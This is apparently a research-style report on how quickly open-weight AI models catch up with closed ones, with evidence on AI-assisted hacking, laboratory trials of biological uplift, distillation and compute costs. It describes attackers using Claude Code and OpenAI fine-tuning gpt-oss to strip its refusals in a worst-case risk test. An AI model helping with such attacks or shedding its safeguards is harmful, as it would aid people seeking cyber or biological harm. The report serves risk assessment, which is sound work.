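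People probably know more about attacks that use closed models because the developers of those models monitor their use. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations. Anthropic had detected the activity on its own service and banned the accounts. Risky Biz's *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* describes a lone hacker who relied on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both closed. Developers can't monitor open-weight models that people run privately, so a count of known cases would make open models look safer than they are.

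Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers had avoided AI agents partly because using closed services risked exposing them, and that GLM-5.2 removed that risk. If Saxe is right, forecasters should pay most attention to when an open model becomes good enough for an attacker's purposes, which may be well before it matches the best closed model. The argument is plausible, but it depends on a guess about why attackers held back.

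Risky Biz judged that attackers could not simply tell an open model to run a whole campaign, but that experts were already using such models to find flaws and work faster. The Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a warning at about the same time. Lawfare takes this to mean that the alliance no longer thinks anyone can confine AI's hacking abilities to well-meaning users.

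Exploits are appearing sooner after flaws become public, as we would expect if AI is helping attackers. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) reproduces data from the Zero Day Clock, a public tracker that covers 3,549 vulnerabilities with known exploits. A curve fitted to the data reaches a median delay of one day between disclosure and exploit in 2028. However, the paper says the data do not prove that AI caused the decline. The data may also overstate the decline, because slower exploits for recent flaws have yet to appear.

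Open models help defenders too. During a breach of its systems in 2026, Hugging Face found that commercial models refused to analyse material from the attack, so it used GLM-5.2 on its own servers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, believes a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. The Firefox experiment partly supports both views. GLM-5.3 built each attack in less than two days, but the researchers reported the second flaw, which led Mozilla to fix it for everyone who installed the next update.

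## Does the pattern carry over to biological weapons?

The pattern carries over to written knowledge about biology but, on present evidence, not to laboratory work. Language models that anyone can download probably now answer virology questions better than most virologists. But in the only large randomised trial in a laboratory, novices who had the best closed models of mid-2025 completed the main sequence of tasks no more often than novices who had only the internet. Biology only partly shares the conditions that favoured amateurs elsewhere, which explains much of the difference. A published base model gives anyone access to expert knowledge, but laboratory attempts are slow and expensive, and a mistake may not show for days.

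### Tests of written knowledge

The most demanding written tests measure the ability to troubleshoot an experiment that has gone wrong. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's closed model o3, released in April 2025, did better than 94% of virology experts on such questions in the experts' own specialties.

AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives similar results. Experts with doctorates scored 44% on AISI's biology troubleshooting questions, and the best models scored a little over 80%. AISI also asked people without a scientific background to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing feasible instructions as those with only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the model group would have.

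*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices using language models with novices using only the internet on eight sets of computer-based tasks relevant to biosecurity. The novices with models were about four times as accurate. They also beat experts without models on three of the four sets with expert scores. But the models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were not getting the best out of them.

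Closed models have improved since then. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 by asking biologists with doctorates to plan a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with the model scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. The graders did not consider any plan fully workable.

Fewer biology scores are available for the open-weight models of 2026. AISI found that by late 2025 every frontier model it tested beat human experts at troubleshooting. The best open-weight models have since matched closed models from early 2026 on general tests. A freely downloadable model can therefore very likely beat most experts on written virology questions now.

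### OpenAI's test of its own open model

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) is the most careful published attempt to measure what a malicious user could get from an open-weight language model. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned the model until it almost never refused a harmful request, then trained it further on biology problems while it had access to a web browser. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and a computing budget of more than a million dollars but could not have trained such a model from scratch.

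On OpenAI's four in-house biology tests, the modified model scored one point above o3 on one and below it on the other three. On four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. It remained well below human experts at finding errors in laboratory instructions. OpenAI had filtered biological material out of the model's training data, but this had no visible effect on its biology scores.

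Later writers often reduce these results to a gap of about one percentage point. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), for example, puts gpt-oss 1.2 percentage points behind OpenAI's frontier closed model on questions about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting. But Wallace and colleagues' summary reports a one-point difference on the tacit-knowledge test, with gpt-oss ahead. The 1.2 figure may refer to an unmodified version of the model or to an average. Either way, it comes from written tests of one pair of models and does not measure the gap in biology as a whole.

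The study's dates are more useful. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and gpt-oss less than four months later, so the lag at o3's level was short. OpenAI did not rate o3 "High" on its risk scale, the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. But in July 2025, before releasing gpt-oss, it treated another closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out such help. Open models seem likely to trail closed ones by six to eight months on unfamiliar tasks. If the same lag holds in biology, they reached ChatGPT Agent's level in early 2026. That is only an inference from general tests, and nobody seems to have checked it directly.

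OpenAI had a commercial interest in finding gpt-oss safe to release. However, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only gpt-oss for harm, which made it look more dangerous in comparison with other open-weight models. They concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability to what people could already download.

### Novices in a laboratory

A non-profit called Active Site ran the main laboratory trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025, and Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported it in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind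 and OpenAI, and the researchers had arranged access without the usual safety filters. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions in an equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which of the supplied materials to use.

The three central tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed all three, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The staff who judged the results did not know which group each person was in.

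Because so few people succeeded, this comparison could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They therefore also combined the results from all the tasks in a single statistical model after the fact. From this, they estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight harm) to 2.62.

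Other measures also point to modest help. About 69% of the group with models managed to grow cells, compared with 55% of the group without them, and they did so about six days sooner. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. But its members' confidence in the models fell between the second week and the eighth, and both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource.

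Little other evidence of this kind exists. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, had only ten participants and found a small advantage that could easily have been due to chance. AISI has reported that novices in its internal studies can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. But AISI gave no figures, and the heavier users may simply have been more determined. In the Active Site trial, heavier users did slightly better at growing cells, but the difference was well within what chance could produce. No later randomised laboratory trial seems to have tested the models of 2026. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026), a review, suggests that models may help people much more with digital analysis than with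 physical work.

### Bad advice or missing skill?

Many people first took the trial's result as evidence that novices lacked hands-on skill, which no chatbot could supply. In November 2026, researchers at SecureBio and RAND, an American research institute, reported a different explanation for part of the result. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a fourth colleague, 2026) draws on the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models.

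The DNA task begins with a step that needs no laboratory skill, choosing the right pieces of DNA from a supplied set. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the model group who got as far as requesting materials asked for the right pieces. Only 12 completed the task, which made hands-on work look like the main obstacle. But many people had requested both right and wrong pieces and then used the wrong ones. According to the notebooks, 27 people used the wrong pieces in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 of the 60 who could have succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29) instead of 21% (12 of 56).

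The 41% may be too high, because people who chose correctly were probably more capable in general. Even at that rate, perfect advice at this step would have raised the number who completed the task from 12 to about 25 of the 60, and they would still have had two other tasks to complete. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly worded questions better. A new trial might therefore find more uplift, though probably less than one would expect from the gains on written tests.

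### What is tacit knowledge?

*Tacit knowledge* is skill that people pass on through practice and personal contact because they can't easily put it into words. The best-known argument for its importance to weapons is *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. The American nuclear weapon designers they interviewed described a craft that took years to learn from older colleagues and depended on judgement as much as calculation. If that is right, a country that stopped testing and training designers could gradually lose the ability to make such weapons, even if it kept every document.

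MacKenzie and Spinardi also noted that the British and Soviet bomb programmes each took at least as long as the original American project, even though Britain employed scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and a spy had given the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American design. This evidence is suggestive but not decisive, because both countries also had to build plants to make the explosive material, which would have taken years even with perfect knowledge.

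If tacit knowledge matters as much in biology, a language model can't supply everything a novice lacks, since it learned mainly from text. But the term covers very different things. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues at SecureBio, 2026) distinguishes three kinds. *Somatic* tacit knowledge is muscle memory, such as handling liquids accurately. *Weak* tacit knowledge is expert judgement that somebody could write down but usually hasn't. *Communal* tacit knowledge is held by a group whose members each know part of the work.

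Jia and colleagues think that people overrate the importance of somatic tacit knowledge. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without. Diagnosing a new kind of failure can take years. They also argue that the simplest forms of misuse need only basic skills, which many people have. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022. However, most of those graduates learned with a teacher and working instructions, so the number of degrees is weak evidence of what people can learn alone.

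The Active Site trial supports part of Jia and colleagues' argument. More than half of the participants without models learned to grow cells within eight weeks, although the researchers had expected this to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge. The trial supports the argument less on the longer sequence, which very few people completed.

Models are most likely to help with the weak kind of tacit knowledge, since troubleshooting questions test whether a model can explain unwritten judgement. OpenAI calls one of its written tests "Tacit Knowledge". But a written test can cover only knowledge that somebody has put into words, so a high score is very weak evidence that a model can help with muscle memory.

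### The Nth Country Experiment

Between 1964 and 1967, the American government's laboratory at Livermore, California, tested whether a country with no secret information could design a nuclear weapon, and so become the next, or "Nth", country to have one. Three physicists with new doctorates and no experience of weapons attempted a design using only published sources. When they wanted to run an experiment, they described it on paper, and experienced designers worked out what the result would have been.

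After about three person-years of work, the newcomers had a design that the laboratory's specialists judged would have produced a large nuclear explosion, even though they had chosen the more difficult of the two basic types of weapon. So a few capable people new to the field could get through the design stage with openly available knowledge, long before anyone could ask a language model for help.

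The experiment is much weaker evidence about building a weapon. The Livermore physicists did not have to make the explosive material, machine any parts or assemble anything. The Manhattan Project spent about four-fifths of its budget on the plants that produced the material, and about 4% on Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb. The physicists also had expert feedback on every imaginary test, which a real newcomer would lack. They did not have to discover their own practical mistakes, the task where tacit knowledge should matter most.

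The difficulty of getting nuclear material has held back countries and terrorists that might have managed to design a weapon. Biological weapons are more worrying in this respect because they need no comparable industry, and ordinary laboratories use much of the same equipment. Governments and suppliers can restrict dangerous organisms and check orders for synthetic DNA, but these controls are a much weaker barrier than the cost of a nuclear industry. Biological security therefore depends more on people lacking knowledge and skill, and language models make at least the knowledge easier to get.

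### What experts forecast

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in 2025, reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters with strong records. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if language models reached several hypothetical levels of ability, one of which was matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

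The experts also estimated that the risk would fall back to about 0.4% if companies kept capable models closed and protected them against attempts to bypass their restrictions, and if governments required suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA. This estimate assumed that people could get the ability only from closed models. Once an equally capable open-weight model is available, keeping other models closed and protected does much less to reduce the risk, and only the screening still works as planned.

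The experts' timing estimates were much too late. Most expected models to match the virologists only after 2030, but tests with SecureBio found that o3 had already done so by April 2025, around the time the institute was finishing its work. By that August, a modified version of gpt-oss was about level with o3 on a set of tests that included virology troubleshooting. Anyone with a large enough computer can run gpt-oss.

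A second survey by the institute made the opposite mistake. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results of the Active Site trial. They included 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate predictions. These are the median predictions and the results for the share of novices who would complete all three central tasks:

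| | Internet only (%) | With language models (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30 | 40 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12 | 27 |
| Superforecasters | 8 | 16 |
| Actual result | 6.6 | 5.2 |

The virologists were furthest from the result, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. The samples were small, though, so this ranking of the groups is uncertain.

In the two surveys, experts expected test scores to rise much more slowly than they did, and overestimated what novices could do with the same models. Forecasters should therefore not treat a virology test score, high or low, as a measure of practical ability.

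Parry and colleagues also asked how the trial changed people's views. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. It would rise to 0.7% if 25% of novices with models and 5% of those without succeeded in a repeat of the trial. But the median forecast was that only 7% of novices with models would succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030.

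Oddly, this group started from 0.3%, the same baseline as the group in the first survey, even though o3 had by then met the virology condition that was supposed to help raise the risk to 1.5%. The estimates do not strictly conflict, because the groups and questions differed and the higher figure also assumed other abilities. But the later group evidently did not see the test result as a reason to multiply its estimate by five.

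### Concern and doubt

People who worry about biological misuse can accept that the average novice will fail, because one success among many attempts would be enough, as with amateur images. Five people in the Active Site trial completed the central tasks without AI. If models doubled that rate, twice as many people would be capable, though nearly all novices would still fail.

But a crowd would help less with biological weapons than it does with images, because each attempt takes far longer. The trial's 153 participants had up to 156 hours each, almost 24,000 hours in total, and nine of them finished the sequence. Few people want to cause an epidemic, and those who do can't openly compare results or ask for help the way the volunteers who improved image generators did, so the success rate among a few isolated people matters more than the size of a hypothetical crowd.

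A better reason for concern is that novices may be the wrong people to test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts in neighbouring fields may use models to fill gaps in their knowledge. These experts already have manual skills and can recognise bad advice. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which Anthropic blocked scientists who had used Claude for research that might have supported the development of biological weapons. The cases show that trained people bring these questions to models, and that the operator of a closed service can sometimes detect this use, which the developer of a downloaded model can't. They don't show that anyone meant harm, because such research often has legitimate purposes.

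Researchers do not know how much models help trained people in the laboratory, because no published randomised trial has tested it. The biologists who used Mythos Preview wrote better plans, but the plans still had flaws. A plan can also fail for reasons that no one discovers until they try it. It is therefore reasonable to worry that models could help experts, but there is less evidence for this than for the modest help they give novices.

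Sceptics can also point to past attempts. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, premises and trained scientists in the early 1990s, but failed to produce an effective biological weapon. Historians and sociologists often cite such failures as evidence that tacit knowledge matters. However, some of the cult's failures came from poor scientific judgement, which a good adviser might have corrected, so the case is weaker evidence about groups that have a capable AI model.

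The absence of a catastrophe since capable open models appeared is even less reassuring. If the annual risk of an epidemic is 0.3%, the chance of ten years without one is about 97%. If the risk is 1.5%, the chance is still about 86%, so ten such years would barely help distinguish the two estimates. Warnings without published evidence don't help much either. CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026) reports one made in October by Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's security service MI5. He may have information that the public lacks, but outsiders can't judge how much weight his warning deserves.

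The Active Site trial has flaws that could mislead either side. The researchers made the work easier than a real attempt by supplying the laboratory and materials and dividing the process into separate tasks. They may also have made it harder, because participants had only eight weeks, could not study outside the sessions and used models that now look weak. None of the participants had real training. A trial that used a 2026 open-weight model and included both biology graduates and novices would do more to settle the disagreement than another written test.

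## What could make the lag longer or shorter?

Forecasts for hacking and biology are both based on the recent lag of several months. That lag depends on what a few companies, mostly Chinese, chose to publish and on how much it cost them to catch up, and either could change quickly.

### GLM-5.3, from training to release

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, about two months after GLM-5.2. According to Z.ai, both use the same 753-billion-parameter base model, and "every gain comes from post-training". Post-training is everything a developer does after the base model's first long pass over text.

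Most of it was reinforcement learning. Z.ai put the model in simulated workspaces, set it tasks and rewarded successful attempts. In one task, the model had to find out why a machine-learning program had slowed down, fix it and prove that the fix did no harm. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai's developers could not build enough workspaces themselves, so they had AI agents build more. A separate agent checked that each task was solvable and graded the attempts. Z.ai trusted a grader only if it passed a correct solution and failed an unfinished one.

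The score rose from 4.6 to 28.3 on Terminal Bench 3.0, a test of long computer tasks, but only from 54.7 to 62.5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of academic knowledge, even with tools. This fits the earlier evidence that further training draws out abilities more easily than it adds knowledge. But Z.ai has far more computing power than hobbyists do, and it got a second large improvement from a base model it had already trained once.

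Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety work because the model's hacking ability had grown faster than the company expected. Meanwhile, it sold access through its own service and reserved the most sensitive features for selected security partners. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese laboratory publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026).

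The weights came out on 28 August, as promised. Patrick Cornelißen, in *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum* (2026), notes that outsiders can't judge what the two weeks achieved. The licence lets almost anyone use, modify and sell the model. Only companies with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer it as a service must first pass a security review by Z.ai.

The two-week delay matters little to a forecaster compared with the two months between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, because anyone watching only for new base models would have missed the improvement.

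### A few companies decide

Özcan and colleagues found in 2025 that developers had no common standard for when to release weights, so one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. The Next Web reported that the White House's voluntary reviews of new models for hacking risk cover only closed models.

Companies also change their minds about releasing open models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) recounts that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay in 2024 called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", but that by early 2026 Meta was reportedly planning to keep its next model closed, at least at first. Alibaba also seemed to be moving towards closed releases. Baidu, another Chinese company, moved towards open ones, citing DeepSeek's success with an open-weight model.

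Financial pressure could lead more developers to stop releasing their models openly. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst called the company's commercial position "completely unsustainable", eWeek reports. Z.ai might decide that it can't afford to give away its best product.

If the leading open-weight developer keeps a model closed, the effect on the lag depends on how good the second-best open-weight model is. In August the effect would have been small, because GLM-5.3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 were tied at 60 points on Artificial Analysis's index. By December, the best open-weight model on the index that Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. If Moonshot had kept it closed and Amazon's Ergo had been next, the lag would have been 177 days. Forecasters should therefore track the second-best open-weight model as well as the best, and allow for the lag to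 jump by several months if the leader stops publishing.

### Cheaper training and bigger budgets

The computing needed to train a model to a given level falls every year as methods improve. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that it falls about sixfold a year. This helps followers catch up, but the leaders have much more computing. Epoch AI found that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

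A simple calculation shows how the two effects combine. Suppose the leader trains with *R* times as much computing as the follower, and shortcuts such as distillation make the follower's computing go *s* times as far. If the computing required falls by a factor of *g* each year, the follower catches up after

*L* = 12 · ln(*R* / *s*) / ln *g* months

With *g* = 6, the results are:

| Leader's advantage in computing (*R*) | Saving from shortcuts (*s*) | Lag (months) |
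|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 15 |
| 10 | 3 | 8 |
| 20 | 3 | 13 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 |

The formula leaves out the time a follower needs to learn new methods and run the training, which would lengthen the lag. It also holds the follower's computing power constant. If that power doubled every year, the eight-month lag would shrink to just under six months.

DeepSeek R1 provides a rough check on the formula. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and guesses that OpenAI's o1 took ten times as many. Without shortcuts, the formula gives a lag of 15 months. The measured lag behind o1-preview was between 4.3 and 8.5 months, which implies that shortcuts and better engineering cut the computation DeepSeek needed by a factor of roughly three to five. Because the figure for o1 is speculative, this shows only that the formula is not wildly wrong.

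The leaders' advantage in any single training run may be smaller than their budgets suggest, which is a reason to expect short lags. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. But Kaplan also called computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because laboratories need it to test ideas. Larger budgets may therefore help the leaders mainly by letting them find new methods first.

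Each doubling of the leaders' computing advantage adds about four and a half months to the lag if nothing else changes. Faster progress in methods shortens the lag, but only if followers learn the methods too. If the computing required fell tenfold a year instead of sixfold, the eight-month lag would shrink to about six months.

### How much does distillation help?

Epoch AI considers three ways a poorer laboratory could catch up: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods and training on the leaders' models. Only the last clearly helps followers more than leaders. The author guesses that it shrinks a tenfold gap in computing power severalfold but does not close it.

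*The Distillation Game* (2026) reports a small experiment in which distillation helped much more on school mathematics than on competition problems. Researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, on mathematics problems. It solved 3.4% of a set of school problems after training on questions and final answers alone, and 52% to 55% after training on worked solutions from OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's closed models. On harder competition problems, the worked solutions raised its score from 11% to between 12% and 16%.

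The size of the student model also affects how much it gains from distillation. Epoch AI compares versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 distilled from DeepSeek R1. R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, the version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. A company with a large base model of its own can therefore gain much more from distillation than a hobbyist with a small one.

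American AI companies forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that Anthropic later attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, and 3.4 million over 17 days in June and July to Z.ai. American security agencies made similar accusations on 8 September.

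China's Ministry of Commerce called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times. Chen and Li also complained that the American advisory offered no evidence. Anthropic gave more detail, but it has an interest in the conclusion because it competes with these companies and supports limits on chip exports to China.

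People disagree about how much distillation has helped narrow the gap between Chinese and American models, and the answer matters for forecasts. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation published by AsiaOne, reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. An American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

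Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, has made the most detailed case that distillation matters less than policymakers in Washington think. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from February, he judged DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. He estimated that Moonshot's and MiniMax's came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully, but he did not consider distillation crucial. In August, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives to open models*, he explained why he expected its importance to fall. Outputs from a stronger model help a model get started in a new domain, but in the long reinforcement learning that follows, it has to learn from its own attempts.

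Both pieces came out before Anthropic's September figures. At Lambert's 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, about ten times his earlier total. Z.ai's alleged exchanges took place just before it released GLM-5.3, whose improvement came entirely from post-training. This does not show that Claude's outputs caused the improvement, because we don't know how many of the exchanges Z.ai used for training. Distillation has probably shortened the lag by some months without explaining most of the catching up.

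Better evidence may come soon, because Anthropic has introduced safeguards that, by its own early figures, leave distillers with 90% to 99% less data. Z.ai had planned to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, in November but has not. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) quotes a source who blames the delay partly on such safeguards. However, new American chip restrictions took effect in the same month, so it will be hard to tell which measure caused any later slowdown.

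In the formula, losing a threefold saving would lengthen the lag from 8 months to 15. This is best treated as an upper limit because, as Lambert points out, good open-weight models can also act as teachers. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent laboratories most and large technology companies least. Even that would matter, since independent laboratories such as Moonshot and Z.ai have made several of the leading open-weight models.

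### Published methods, staff and leaks

Ideas spread through papers, gossip and people who change jobs. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's model for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team nearly reproduced within seven months. Knowing that something is possible also helps rivals, because they can then commit money to it with confidence. But even a follower who understood a new method on the day of release would still need perhaps three months to train a model.

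These exchanges work in both directions. Leaders read open research too, as they did with Muon and YaRN, and they hire researchers from poorer laboratories more easily than they lose them. Cloutier and colleagues describe the result as a cycle in which one laboratory jumps ahead with a new kind of model, others work out how it did so, and the gap closes until the next jump. Lags should therefore be shorter for abilities that come from a known method, and longer when a closed model uses a method nobody else understands.

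A leak or theft could reduce the lag to almost nothing, as a leak nearly did for LLaMA. Rare events like this are weak evidence about the typical lag, so a forecast can better account for them with a small separate probability, which rises as more people and companies hold a copy of the weights.

### Limits on chips

An American rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences meant to restrict Chinese companies' use of large numbers of advanced American chips in data centres abroad. People familiar with Moonshot told The Business Times that the company expected the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or longer if it lost all access to overseas computing.

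If Moonshot alone set the pace for open-weight models, doubling the interval between its releases would add about three months to the average lag, even if each new model were as close to the frontier on release day as before. Other companies would fill some of the gaps. Some could also keep improving existing models, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.4, released on 23 November and built on a model with about 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large.

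Export limits are more likely to lengthen the lag gradually than to stop Chinese progress. Epoch AI thought in April that the gap was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years. It considered later years less predictable because China may make, smuggle or rent more chips. Limits on training don't affect models that people have already downloaded.

### Models that stay inside the laboratory

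A closed laboratory can keep its best model for its own staff or a few approved customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Outsiders then can't collect the outputs they need for distillation. The laboratory can also use the model to speed up its research, which Epoch AI thinks could widen the gap in ability even if the gap in computing power stayed the same.

If the leading laboratories stopped releasing better models, the published lag would shrink as open-weight models caught up with the best public ones. The time between a laboratory first having a capability and its open release could still be growing. Forecasters should therefore measure the lag from the date a laboratory first had the capability, if it reports one.

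### Free to download, expensive to run

Amateurs can download GLM-5.3, but few have a computer that can run it well. The model is a *mixture of experts*, which means it uses only some of its parameters for each token, about 40 billion of the 753 billion. This keeps the calculation modest, but different tokens need different parameters, so a computer has to hold all of them in memory to run the model quickly.

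Cornelißen lists versions of GLM-5.3 from 1,508 gigabytes, uncompressed, down to 217, where the quality suffers noticeably. Estimated at the same level of compression as the middle versions of GLM-5.3, the sizes compare like this:

| Model | Parameters | Approximate size, compressed to about four bits each | What can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 13 to 17 GB | One gaming card |
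| GLM-5.3 Flash | 320 billion | 155 to 200 GB | A computer with very large memory |
| GLM-5.3 | 753 billion | 365 to 467 GB | A Mac with 512 GB of memory |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB or more | A server or cluster |

The Mac costs a little over €10,000 and can only just load the 467-gigabyte version. *GLM-5.3: new post-training and cyber benchmarks* (2026), by the technology company noze, mentions a cheaper method, a program that runs GLM-5.2 with about 25 gigabytes of memory by reading the experts from disk as needed. This is very slow. If each token required reading 10 gigabytes from a fast drive, a 20,000-token answer would take about eight hours.

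For most people, paying for access would be far cheaper than buying the Mac. Z.ai charges $4.40 per million tokens of output, so the price of the Mac would buy more than two billion tokens. Cornelißen concludes that the release lowers the barrier for attackers less than the headlines suggest, because anyone who can afford the hardware could already have paid for a subscription. The release does free attackers from a provider's control, but that matters most to well-funded attackers and less to a lone amateur.

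Size also limits how much amateurs can change these models, because even LoRA has to run the whole model during training. The download page for GLM-5.3 listed 37 compressed versions but only three fine-tuned ones, while Civitai hosts more than 100,000 fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion has been available for much longer, and some people may have fine-tuned GLM-5.3 without publishing the result. Still, volunteers seem to make the largest language models easier to run much more often than they change what those models can do.

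For misuse by companies, governments or criminals with money, a forecaster can use the release date of the large model. For misuse by individuals working alone at home, it is better to use the date when a model of about 30 billion parameters reaches the same level. Cheaper memory or better compression would make that date earlier.

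## How should a forecaster use this evidence?

A forecaster should take the lag between closed and open models from systematic measurements, and use the famous amateur cases mainly to learn which tasks small groups can manage, and how. The forecast also needs the date when closed models reach the dangerous level and the time people then need to use a model to cause harm. For biological weapons, these two can matter far more than the lag.

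### What a famous win is worth

A forecaster can't tell how often amateurs succeed from their well-known successes alone, because nobody has counted the failures, such as face swaps that looked worse than the studio's or home-made speech models that nobody downloaded. Five successes would be a rate of one in ten if hobbyists made 50 serious attempts, but one in 10,000 if they made 50,000.

A rough calculation shows that the wins should barely change a forecaster's estimate of how often hobbyists succeed. If hobbyists have made 100,000 attempts, a success rate of one in 100 would produce about 1,000 successes, and a rate of one in 10,000 would produce about 10. Journalists could find five to write about in either case, since the chance of at least five successes is 97% even at the lower rate. Five reported wins are therefore only about 1.03 times as likely at the higher rate. A forecaster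 who is unsure which of the two rates is right, and who gave the higher one a 20% chance before hearing about the wins, should now give it 20.5%.

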